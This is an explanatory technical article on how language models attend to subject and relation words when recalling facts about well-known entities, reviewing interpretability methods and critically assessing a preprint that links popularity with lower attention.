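# Attention to subject and relation words in factual questions about well-known entities

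## How a language model answers a question about a named entity

A language model can answer "What is the capital of Ireland?" from what it learned in training. The answer depends on the name "Ireland" and the word "capital", and researchers can measure how strongly each layer of the model draws on each word. Published findings conflict on whether a model draws less on those words when the entity is well known. A preprint of November 2024 reports that the words get less attention when the entity is popular and interprets this as a sign of reliance on memory, while other studies link recognised entities and correct answers with stronger attention to the name.

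Each fact in these experiments has three parts: a subject (Ireland), a relation (capital) and an object (Dublin), which is the answer. Some authors call the object the attribute.

A model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common name like "Ireland" is usually one token, but a rarer name is split into several. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, splits "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to the vector at each position. The first comes from a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from earlier positions to later ones. The second comes from a feed-forward network, which transforms each vector separately. Many researchers regard the feed-forward networks as the main store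 of a model's factual knowledge.

The model predicts the first token of its answer from the vector at the last token of the prompt. In the Irish example, that token is the question mark or, in a chat system, a marker that opens the model's turn. The vector starts with no information about Ireland or capitals, and only attention can add it.

### What an attention weight is

An attention head computes a query vector $q_r$ for the position that receives information and a key vector $k_c$ for each position that could supply it. The product of the two is a score for how well they match. The head then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

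$$A_{rc} = \frac{\exp(q_r \cdot k_c / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{c' \le r} \exp(q_r \cdot k_{c'} / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here $A_{rc}$ is the weight that position $r$ gives to position $c$, and $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The sum stops at $r$ because a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Row $r$ of the table $A$ contains all the weights for position $r$. The row adds up to 1 because each weight's denominator is the sum of the numerators in that row.

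An attention head can give the subject a low weight because it matches the subject weakly or because it matches another token strongly. For example, if a head at the final position can draw on only three tokens, with scores of 2 for "What", 0 for "capital" and 1 for "Ireland", the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the score of "What" rises to 3 and the other scores stay the same, the weight on "Ireland" falls to 0.11.

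The attention weight also doesn't reflect the content at a position. A head multiplies each weight by the position's transformed content before passing it on, so while some studies average the weights over heads, others measure the size of this product (the contribution norm).

### Three steps from question to answer

Most work on factual recall starts from an account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Geva, Bastings and colleagues developed it for two models, GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion). They gave each model about 1,200 unfinished statements, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those the model completed correctly, so their account describes successful recall.

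Geva and colleagues' main tool was attention blocking. The experimenter picks a receiving position and a supplying position and replaces the attention score between them with minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the attention weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights in the row grow so that they still sum to one. If the correct answer then becomes much less probable, the model needed information that was passing through that connection. Geva and colleagues blocked the connection in several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), since information blocked in one layer may pass in the next.

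In the first step of their account, the early layers gradually add associated facts to the vector at the subject's last token, the only subject token that can draw on the whole name. The researchers converted this vector into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. For "Iron Man", the top of GPT-2's list included Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark. They then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, which came close to 50% in the middle and upper layers. Switching off a run of early feed-forward networks cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

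Next, information about the relation reaches the final position. When the researchers blocked attention from the final position to the non-subject tokens, the probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45%. This drop peaked in earlier layers than the drop from blocking attention to the subject.

The third step is extraction. In the middle and upper layers, attention heads called recall heads carry the one attribute specified by the relation from the subject's last token to the final position. Blocking the subject tokens in these layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the statements in GPT-2, the attention update in at least one layer had the eventual answer as its top-ranked token. With the subject blocked, that share dropped to 30.2%. The heads seem to select the attribute themselves, because just before extraction the answer ranked around 1,000th on average in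 the subject's own vector.

Part of the measured effect comes from blocking the first token of the prompt, rather than the subject or the relation. Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking the first token usually hurts the prediction, whatever that token is. When they left it unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, and in GPT-J the effect of blocking the other tokens in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to under 5%. The two separate peaks remained, so the order of events still seems well supported.

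Some prompts start with the subject, as in "Beats Music is owned by", and others start with the relation, as in "What is the capital of Ireland?" Geva and colleagues split their data by word order and found that subject information reached the final position in the same range of layers in both cases. Blocking the other tokens disrupted the prediction more, and over more layers, when those tokens came first, which the researchers attribute to the same first-position effect.

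They also defined the relation loosely, as every token outside the subject, including words like "is" and "by". *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of factual recall across languages, repeats the experiment with hand-marked relation words. Blocking either the subject or the relation words caused large drops in layers 10 to 20 for both English and non-English prompts, so the relation words themselves do matter.

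### How well the account has aged

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "canonical picture" in which subject information accumulates at the last subject token and attention then moves relation information onward. Newer experiments have complicated this picture, mostly its first step.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, scrambled the subject with noise and restored one component at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. In GPT and LLaMA models, the early feed-forward networks contributed most to restoring the answer, as the account predicts. In Qwen models, the early attention layers contributed most. The four models they discuss in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A second test, in which they cut out the early attention layers, at first failed to confirm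 the Qwen result, but the difference between the model families reappeared when they zeroed the outputs of whole components, a blunter intervention.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers the enrichment needs in two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced Merkel's vector at the layers being tested with the one the model computes for Bill Gates. If the answer was still "German", the model could do without those layers. For most facts, the necessary layers were few, not adjacent, and in the early to middle part of the model. Most facts also had at least one backup set of layers, larger and deeper in the model, that could do the same job.

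The broad sequence holds up reasonably well, while the details vary by model family and by fact. The layer therefore matters when measuring attention. If a head at the final position gives little weight to "Ireland", that may be uninformative about recall when the head is in layer 3, but it could matter a great deal when the head is two-thirds of the way up the model.

### What popularity measures

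Researchers would ideally measure how well known an entity is by counting how often it appears in a model's training text. They can seldom do this, because companies rarely publish the text, and finding every mention of an entity among billions of tokens takes a lot of computation and is error-prone. They use proxies instead. The most common is the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page, which reflects how many readers look for it. Another is the number of site links on its page in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Each site link leads to an article about the entity, usually in a different language edition, so the count reflects how widely editors have covered it. Below, "popularity" means a score on one of these proxies unless a study uses another measure.

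Exposure to a topic in training clearly affects recall. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references and found that quality rises along an S-shaped curve with a combination of model size and the topic's presence in training data. Across 16 models, the curve accounted for about 60% of the variation in quality.

In their classic paper *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations. They built it by fitting Wikidata facts into hand-written templates, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly page views. Across ten models, accuracy rose with the logarithm of popularity for almost every relation, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 in the strongest GPT-3 model and about 0.1 in a small one. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects.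 On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 20-billion-parameter model got 16% right and the strongest GPT-3 model 19%.

Questions about which country something is in were an exception to this pattern, with high accuracy regardless of the entity's popularity. Mallen and colleagues think the models were guessing from surface clues, such as what a name sounds like. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the model retrieved the fact.

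### Popularity and accuracy in recent models

Those models are long out of date, and the gap is different in newer ones. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 newer models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated encoding from recall, which PopQA measures together. A model encodes a fact if it can supply the fact when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. It recalls the fact only if it can also answer four free-standing questions, two asking for the object and two for the subject.

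Google's Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Among the encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones when it had to answer without reasoning first. Letting it reason narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Popular entities now seem to have an advantage mostly because facts about them are easier to recall. If attention heads retrieve these facts, popularity could plausibly affect attention, but Calderon and colleagues measured only the models' answers, not their internal workings.

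Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, got less clear-cut results with a different test. They told models to list everything they could about an entity, rather than answer questions, and compared the list with facts from Wikipedia and other web pages. Recall is the share of these reference facts that the list covers, and precision is the share of listed facts that the reference texts support. They measured popularity by the number of statements on the entity's Wikidata page, which is an unusual proxy. They ran the popularity test in June 2026 on 200 entities per group.

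| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.472 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.69 | 0.642 | 0.622 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.472 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.374 | 0.428 | 0.480 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.434 |

A listed fact lowers precision even if the reference passages merely fail to mention it, so the GPT-5.4 rows don't establish that the model makes more mistakes about famous entities. The prompt also told the models to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for obscure ones. A longer list probably covers more of the reference material but also includes more claims that the material doesn't support. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures, and Llama 4 Scout hardly changed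 on either. None of these figures measures accuracy on questions like the Irish one.

"What is the capital of Norway?" is among the easiest factual questions for a language model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a preprint from the company Pine AI, ranks questions by how large a model must be to answer them reliably. It places this one in the lowest of seven tiers, which models with 0.1 to 0.5 billion parameters can answer. The highest tier includes a question about the location of Tadekho Hill, a mountain in Canada.

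The popularity of an individual entity is a poor predictor of what a model knows about it. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to predict how accurately a model would answer questions about a subject. Popularity had a correlation with accuracy of 0.32 at best, while a simple predictor they trained on the model's internal vectors for the subject reached 0.60 to 0.68.

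## How attention to subject and relation words is measured across layers

Researchers usually plot attention to the subject as a curve across the model's layers. Most of the evidence comes from Meta's Llama-2 models, which have 32 layers of 32 heads in the 7-billion-parameter version and 80 layers of 64 heads in the 70-billion one. When the smaller version reads a 12-token question, the final position alone has 32 × 32 × 12 = 12,288 attention weights. To reduce these weights to a curve, researchers have to decide which tokens count and how to combine the heads, and these choices can change which of two questions shows more attention to the subject.

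### Averaging over the heads

Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, start by marking the constraint tokens, the tokens of a question that the answer must satisfy. In "What is the capital of Ireland?" these are "capital" and "Ireland". For each constraint token they average the attention weight over all the heads in a layer, and then they keep the highest average:

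$$S_\ell(P) = \max_{c \in C(P)} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\ell,h}(c)$$

Here $P$ is one wording of the question, $C(P)$ is its set of constraint tokens, $H$ is the number of heads in a layer, and $A^{\ell,h}(c)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $c$. The score is averaged over ten wordings of each question, then over a batch of 50 questions, which gives one number per layer. The finding that well-known entities get less attention comes from comparing these per-layer averages between the most popular batch and the least popular batch.

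Bajpai and colleagues don't specify which position they read the attention weight from. The final position is the natural choice, but an average over all later positions would also fit their description and would measure something different.

Averaging across heads can also hide the heads that matter. Suppose a layer has four heads and each gives "Ireland" a weight of 0.10, so the average is 0.10. If three of them drop to 0.02 while the fourth, a recall head, rises to 0.26, the average falls to 0.08, even though the head that retrieves the answer now gives the subject more than twice as much weight. A single head has even less influence on the average in a real layer. If one head out of 32 goes from 0.05 to 0.50 and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 0.014.

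Taking the maximum over constraint tokens also hides which word the curve describes. If the average weight on "Ireland" falls from 0.09 to 0.04 while "capital" stays at 0.06, the score falls from 0.09 to 0.06 and now describes the relation rather than the subject. The number of constraint tokens also varies with the wording. "Which city houses the main government of Ireland?" has five marked words instead of two, which makes a high maximum more likely. This shouldn't favour either batch, since both use the same ten wordings for a given relation, but it makes curves for different relations hard to compare.

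The error bars on these curves show how much the score depends on a question's wording. Bajpai and colleagues compute the standard deviation over the ten wordings of each question and average it over the batch. The bars don't show how much the 50 questions differ from one another, so readers can't use them to judge whether the gap between two curves could be due to chance.

A software problem also affects part of the data. Bajpai and colleagues report that, for Llama-2-70B and the relations "occupation" and "screenwriter", scores in the final layers clustered at −1, the starting value in their search for the maximum. Attention weights cannot be negative, so the code apparently found no usable weight in those layers.

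### Keeping the heads separate

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, don't average over heads at all. They read the weights at the final position, $T$, and take the maximum over the constraint tokens $C$ within each head:

$$A^{\ell,h}_{T,C} = \max_{c \in C} A^{\ell,h}_{T,c}$$

They also have a version that uses the contribution norm, the length of the vector $a$ that a token passes on:

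$$a^{\ell,h}_{T,c} = A^{\ell,h}_{T,c}\,\left(x^{\ell-1}_c W^{\ell,h}_V\right) W^{\ell,h}_O, \qquad \left\|a^{\ell,h}_{T,C}\right\| = \max_{c \in C} \left\|a^{\ell,h}_{T,c}\right\|$$

In this formula $x^{\ell-1}_c$ is the vector at token $c$ after the previous layer, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are two matrices that the model learned in training, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. (The original paper writes the indices of this formula in the opposite order.)

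The result is one number per head, or 1,024 numbers for the smallest Llama-2 model and 5,120 for the largest. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a logistic regression on these attention weights to predict whether the answer is correct. This simple statistical model learns a separate coefficient for each head, so a recall head can have a large coefficient even if neighbouring heads contribute little. Coefficients can also be negative, so accurate predictions don't establish that more attention goes with correct answers.

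That claim is based instead on plots of the contribution norms, with one row per question and one column per layer. To get the total for a layer, the researchers add the contribution vectors of all its heads and then take the length of the sum. If two heads contribute equal and opposite vectors, their sum is zero, which is also their net effect inside the model.

The result also depends on whether attention is averaged over heads before or after taking the maximum over words. Suppose one head gives "capital" 0.20 and "Ireland" nothing, while another head does the reverse. Averaging over heads first gives each word 0.10, so the maximum is 0.10. Taking the maximum within each head first gives 0.20 for both heads, so the average is 0.20. Two heads that specialise in different words therefore score lower under the method of Bajpai and colleagues, which averages first, than under the other method.

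The two groups also measure attention to different words. In questions about a single fact, Yuksekgonul and colleagues count only the entity name. One of their prompts asks what year a basketball player was born and then begins the answer with "The player was born in". The player's name is the constraint, and the relation words don't count, even though the prompt ends with one. Bajpai and colleagues count both subject and relation words, and put 16 solved examples of the same relation before the question.

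Those examples make the prompt much longer, so the total attention weight of 1 is divided among more tokens. In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, Ogasa and Arase (2025) multiply each weight by the number of tokens the receiving position can attend to, so that an equal share always equals 1. A weight of 0.05 is an equal share at the 20th token but 20 times an equal share at the 400th. Without a correction like this, weights from the two studies aren't on the same scale.

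### Which part of the name to measure

Yuksekgonul and colleagues measure attention to a subject by taking the maximum over all the tokens in its name. The last token is an obvious alternative because, according to Geva and colleagues, facts about the subject build up there, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that it often gets the most attention. But in the name of the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., "Jr." gets very little attention and "Oubre" gets the most, so measuring only the last token would make attention to the name look very low. Taking the maximum also avoids having to decide which part of a name is its core.

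The maximum can also mislead when names differ in length, because it counts only the token with the highest weight. For example, one name may be a single token with a weight of 0.12, and another may be three tokens with weights of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.05. The first name gets twice as much attention as the second by the maximum (0.12 against 0.06), but less by the sum (0.12 against 0.16).

Rarer names tend to have more tokens, which seriously complicates research on popularity. If a head gives a name a fixed total share of its attention, splitting the name into more tokens lowers the maximum for any one token, so popular entities appear to receive more attention than they do. If each token attracts attention more or less independently, a longer name has more chances of a high maximum, so the bias favors rare entities instead. Neither method corrects for the number of tokens. The simplest remedy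 would be to compare popular and rare names that have the same number of tokens.

### Attention sinks

In many language models, a large part of the attention weight goes to the first token of the prompt, regardless of its meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that Xiao and colleagues coined the term while looking for an efficient way to run models on continuous streams of text. When they kept only a sliding window of recent tokens in memory, the model's predictions became drastically worse as soon as the first few tokens fell out of the window. Keeping four of those first tokens restored performance.

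A sink lowers all the other weights in its row, because each row adds up to 1. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.60 and "Ireland" has 0.08. If the sink grows to 0.80 and the other tokens keep their proportions, the weight on "Ireland" falls to 0.04. Both recipes would show this as a halving, even though "Ireland" still has a fifth of the weight outside the sink. Dividing by that remainder, $A_{T,c} / (1 - A_{T,1})$, would give 0.20 in both cases. Neither recipe includes this step, so a change in the sink can look like a change in attention to the subject. The sink is large enough that the attention plots in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* leave the first token out of the colour scale, because including it would make the other tokens hard to see.

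The size of the sink also varies by layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B the weight on the first token is low in the initial layers and jumps around layer 2. Some of the difference in subject weights between the very first layers and later layers may therefore come from the sink rather than the subject.

Researchers agree less about what causes sinks. In the same Llama-2 model, the length of the vector at the first token increases sharply at exactly the layer where the sink appears, and the researchers take this increase as the trigger. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sinks persisted after a change to the attention layers eliminated such extreme values, which counts against the increase as a general explanation. The paper cites earlier work that attributes sinks to the softmax function. Softmax makes the attention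 weights add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token offers useful information.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. This makes the first token a convenient place for surplus attention weight. The paper also cites a proposal by Barbero and colleagues that attention sinks are useful because they slow the mixing of information between positions.

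Researchers still disagree about whether the sink is empty. Some regard it as a null position for inactive heads, while others think the model stores information there for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, supports the second view by citing a recent analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the output. Geva and colleagues observed that blocking the first token usually hurts the prediction, but this doesn't show which view is right, because blocking an empty sink would also hurt the prediction by shifting its weight to other tokens.

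### Models without sinks

Developers can largely remove attention sinks by adding a gate, a learned control that scales down a head's output. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports that gates eliminated the sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters, even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. When a head has no useful information to add, the gate can reduce its output to almost nothing, so the surplus attention weight no longer has to go to a sink.

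It might seem that attention weights would be easier to interpret in such models, but gates make them less informative in one respect. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for a gated head:

$$\text{output}_h = g_h(x) \odot \text{head}_h, \qquad g_h(x) = \sigma\left(x W^g_h\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ produces values between 0 and 1, $x$ is the vector at the receiving position, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate acts after the softmax, so the weights in each row still add up to 1. Suppose one head gives "Ireland" a weight of 0.30 and has a gate value of 0.1, while another gives it 0.05 and has a gate value of 0.9. If the transformed content has the same length in both heads, the first contributes 0.03 times that length and the second 0.045 times. Averaging the attention weights over heads would therefore give a result dominated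 by the first head, even though it contributes less. Weights within a single head remain comparable because the gate applies equally to all tokens, but any comparison between heads or between questions has to include the gate.

One newer design compared in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* uses one gated attention layer for every three layers that keep a fixed-size running summary. The summary layers have no softmax weights to read, so both methods would cover only a quarter of the attention layers. Both studies used Llama-2, which has ordinary softmax attention throughout, so their measurements may not apply to models of this kind.

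### Weights against norms

Weights and norms can rank the same two tokens differently. A token with a weight of 0.08 and transformed content of length 1.5 makes a contribution of length 0.12. A token with a weight of 0.10 and transformed content of length 1.0 ranks higher by weight, but its contribution has a length of only 0.10.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and recorded each token's weight and content length in all 144 heads. BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage, had very large weights but contributed little. Its weight and content length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For commas and full stops the correlation was −0.25.

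For ordinary tokens it was only −0.06, so there was no systematic cancellation. Content lengths still varied across all tokens, including ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of about 22% of the mean in a typical head. A vector one standard deviation above the mean is therefore roughly 1.5 times as long as one that is one standard deviation below it, the same factor as in the example above. Weights are therefore most misleading for sinks, separators and punctuation. For subject and relation words, they are more likely to mislead when two values are close together.

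Kobayashi and colleagues also found that the more common a word was in BERT's training text, the shorter its transformed content (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length). Its attention weight hardly depended on frequency (0.06), so BERT discounts common words through their content rather than their weights. If current language models treated well-known names the same way, popular subjects would contribute less without any visible change in attention weight. However, the finding may not apply to names, because the most common words in BERT's training text are words like "the" and "of", which carry much less information than an entity name.

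In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German-to-English translation model to match German words with the corresponding English words. The error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. This supports norms as the better measure of where information comes from, at least in a translation model.

Later comparisons are less favourable to norms. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried both weights and norms as input for their regression, and weights predicted factual errors better. Ogasa and Arase used attention features from Llama-3-8B to find unsupported passages in generated text and scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall. Weights did slightly better on question answering (56.3 against 55.6), norms did better on summaries (44.5 against 42.7), and the two were practically equal on descriptions of structured data (55.3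 against 55.2).

These results don't refute Kobayashi and colleagues, because a measure can predict errors well without accurately measuring how much information a token passes on. The contribution norm is by construction closer to measuring that information, but it leaves out the vector's direction. Two contributions of the same length could have opposite effects, one pushing the prediction towards "Dublin" and the other away from it.

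### Attention outside the annotated subject

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* describes a score that takes direction into account. The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise the relation in a text, such as "mother" or "sport", from the contributions that attention heads pass to the position just before the answer. Because the classifier only multiplies and adds, they could divide its decision among the tokens of the prompt:

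$$\text{TokenScore}(j) = \sum_m \Delta W_m \, a_m(j)$$

Here $a_m(j)$ is the part of the classifier's $m$-th input that comes from token $j$, and $\Delta W_m$ measures how strongly that input favours the predicted relation over the alternatives. A positive score counts as evidence for the prediction and a negative score as evidence against it.

In two examples from Llama-3.1-8B, the words with the highest scores did not match the annotated subject. One text describes a sea serpent from Norse mythology called Jörmungandr, "alternately referred to as the Midgard Serpent or World Serpent". The annotated subject is "World Serpent", but the scores were highest on "Jörmungandr", though seemingly not on the last token of the name. In the other example, the annotated subject is the ice hockey player Bob Bourne, but the scores were highest on "Bob Bourne's father". In each case, both the annotated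 subject and the highest-scoring phrase fit the text. Measuring attention only at the annotated words would have given a low value in both examples, even though the heads were drawing on the right entity under another description.

The researchers think such mismatches partly explain why their classifier was much less accurate when it received contributions from only the subject's last token. With five relations to choose from, its accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B was 64.6%, compared with 91.1% when it received contributions from all tokens. Some of that drop is unsurprising because the words that express the relation usually lie outside the subject.

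The scores explain the classifier's decision, not the model's choice of answer, and two illustrative cases don't show how common the problem is. The problem is probably rarer in short questions like the Irish one, which name the subject only once, than in encyclopedia sentences that mention many aliases and family members.

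## The study that finds less attention to well-known entities

The claim that well-known entities get less attention rests on one experiment, which Bajpai and colleagues ran on five Llama-2 models: the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, each in base and chat-tuned versions, and the 70-billion-parameter base model. They wanted to know whether famous entities cause models problems that accuracy scores don't reveal. They were inspired by psycholinguistic research in which, as they describe it, people do better on tasks that seem harder, perhaps because easy tasks don't engage them enough.

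### Design

The questions come from PopQA, which lists Wikipedia page views for the subject and object of each question. For each relation, Bajpai and colleagues rank the questions by the mean of these two numbers, then take the top 50 as the most popular batch and the bottom 50 as the least popular batch.

The study uses ten wordings of each question, the original and nine paraphrases. Its list of paraphrases covers six relations: capital, genre, occupation, religion, screenwriter and sport. Each batch yields 500 prompts per model, for a total of 30,000 across all relations, batches and models. Each end of a ranking still contains only 50 different questions.

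Some of the wordings are vague. "Which urban center holds a central role in" a country could just as well be a question about its largest city, and "In what bracket does" a film "reside?" is barely recognizable as a question about genre. But the prompt opens with an instruction to answer in one word or phrase, followed by 16 randomly chosen questions of the same relation with their answers, and ends with the target question and "A:". A model can infer the relation from those examples, so a low weight on "capital" in the target question is weaker evidence of neglect than it would be if the question stood alone.

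### The attention result

The attention score is highest in the middle layers for both batches, and it is lower for the most popular batch. Bajpai and colleagues show this in their main text for "capital" and "occupation" in the two 7-billion-parameter models. Their supplement covers the other models and relations, and they describe the same pattern throughout in its caption. The only irregularity they mention there is the software problem that affected the 70-billion-parameter model's final layers for "occupation" and "screenwriter". They do not state in the text or captions how large the gap is for any model or relation, or whether it disappears in some of them.

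The discussion calls the attention scores of popular subjects "significantly lower", but the paper reports a significance test only for the similarity between relations, not for attention. The missing test matters because 50 questions per batch is a fairly small sample. Suppose the average scores are 0.05 and 0.06. If the standard deviation within each batch is 0.02, the standard error of the difference is $0.02 \times \sqrt{2/50} = 0.004$. The gap is 2.5 times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the standard error is 0.01, the same size as the gap, which could then easily be due to chance.

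A gap in the same direction for every model and relation would be more convincing than any one pair of curves. But these wouldn't be 30 independent tests, because all five models answer the same questions, and the chat models are further-trained copies of the base models.

Scores also vary most between wordings in the middle layers, and Bajpai and colleagues count this sensitivity as another sign of strain. But scores are also highest in those layers, and larger numbers tend to vary more. For example, doubling every score in a set doubles the standard deviation.

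### "Muscle memory" and "information anxiety"

Bajpai and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a sign that models "overlook essential parts of the query" when they have memorised a lot about the subject. They compare this to muscle memory in humans. They hypothesise that the missing attention makes the later feed-forward networks retrieve facts less consistently, and they follow this up by comparing the paraphrases.

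They call the overall phenomenon information anxiety, which they define as "latent incongruity and strain on the knowledge-retrieval mechanisms of LLMs". The term covers the attention result and the results on paraphrases and similar relations. They don't measure strain separately from these results, so the term labels the observations without explaining them.

It is unrelated to two other uses of "anxiety" in research on language models. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025) studies the anxiety that ChatGPT reports after reading traumatic stories. *Lost in Context* studies "context anxiety", in which reasoning models fail at problems within their ability, partly because they misjudge how many tokens a task requires.

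The comparison with muscle memory doesn't clearly support the pessimistic interpretation, because a practised pianist pays less attention to each finger and usually plays better as a result. Lower attention could likewise mean that the model needs less of it to retrieve a well-learned fact, as another result in the same preprint suggests.

### Answers to popular questions emerge earlier

Bajpai and colleagues also tracked how close each layer comes to the correct answer. After every layer they convert the model's current vector into probabilities for the next token, a technique called the logit lens. They compare these probabilities with an ideal distribution that gives the first token of the correct answer a probability of 1. Their measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

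$$D_\ell = \sum_k \tilde{p}_k \log \frac{\tilde{p}_k}{p^\ell_k} = -\log p^\ell_a$$

Here $p^\ell_k$ is the probability of token $k$ after layer $\ell$, $\tilde{p}$ is the ideal distribution, and $a$ is the correct first token. The sum reduces to one term because $\tilde{p}$ is zero for every other token. A probability of 0.01 for the correct token gives a distance of 4.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69.

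For this test they divided the questions for each relation into five batches of 50 and plotted the first, third and fifth. The distance fell much faster for the most popular batch than for the other two. The probabilities approached the ideal in roughly layers 10 to 15 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter models, 15 to 20 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter models and 30 to 40 of 80 in the largest. In most cases the distance grew again in the final layers, but the correct token still had a higher probability there for more popular questions.

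Bajpai and colleagues argue that faster convergence means "reduced computational processing" and a greater risk of underdeveloped predictions. This is hard to accept as stated, because a Llama-2 model runs every question through all its layers, however early the answer becomes visible, and the higher final probabilities are evidence against underdeveloped predictions.

Easier retrieval of well-known facts would produce the same curves. *DoLa* (2023), which introduces a method for making generated text more factual, compared each layer's prediction with the final one in LLaMA-7B, a predecessor of the smallest model here. Predictions of easy tokens settled from the middle layers onward, while predictions that required factual knowledge were still changing in the last few layers. Perhaps the prediction of a fact as well known as the capital of Ireland settles earlier, more like that of an easy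 token.

### What else could make convergence look early

The distance becomes small only when the model gives the correct answer a high probability, so the curves depend on both how early correct answers emerge and how often the model is correct. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.9 by layer 15 on questions the model answers correctly, and stays at 0.001 on the rest. If the model answers 80% of the popular batch and 30% of the rare batch correctly, the average distances at layer 15 are about 1.5 and 4.9. The popular curve has fallen much further, although the correct answers emerged at the same layer in both batches.

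Correct answers also seem to emerge earlier than wrong ones. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) applied the logit lens to both and found that wrong answers became readable only in the last two layers. Early convergence may therefore partly reflect correctness, and popularity may contribute only because models more often answer questions about popular entities correctly.

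Answer length also matters. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tracked correct answers through several models with a refined version of the logit lens. In Llama-3-8B, one-token answers reached the top ranks around layer 20, but the first token of a longer answer did so only around layer 25. In Pythia-6.9B, the layers were 15 and 25. Since rarer names usually have more tokens, the least popular batch probably contains more long answers, which would delay its curve even if the model had learned all of them.

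There is also a technical question about the lens. Bajpai and colleagues write that they multiply each layer's vector by the embedding matrix, the table that turns input tokens into vectors. The standard formula that Gupta and colleagues give normalises the vector first and then applies the model's output matrix:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^\ell) = W_U \, \text{Norm}_f(h^\ell)$$

Here $h^\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $\text{Norm}_f$ is the model's final normalisation, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. Llama-2 has different input and output matrices, so using the preprint's formula literally would distort the probabilities, though the code may well have used the standard version. Even the standard version can be unreliable in earlier layers, where the model may encode information differently than at the end. Gupta and colleagues therefore used a lens with a trained correction for each layer.

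### Whether popular subjects need less attention

Even with these reservations, the convergence result makes it hard to infer from low attention that a model isn't using the entity's name. A model that answers "Dublin" for Ireland and "Oslo" for Norway must use the country's name, because the rest of the question is identical. Less attention to the name then means a smaller attention weight was enough to identify the country.

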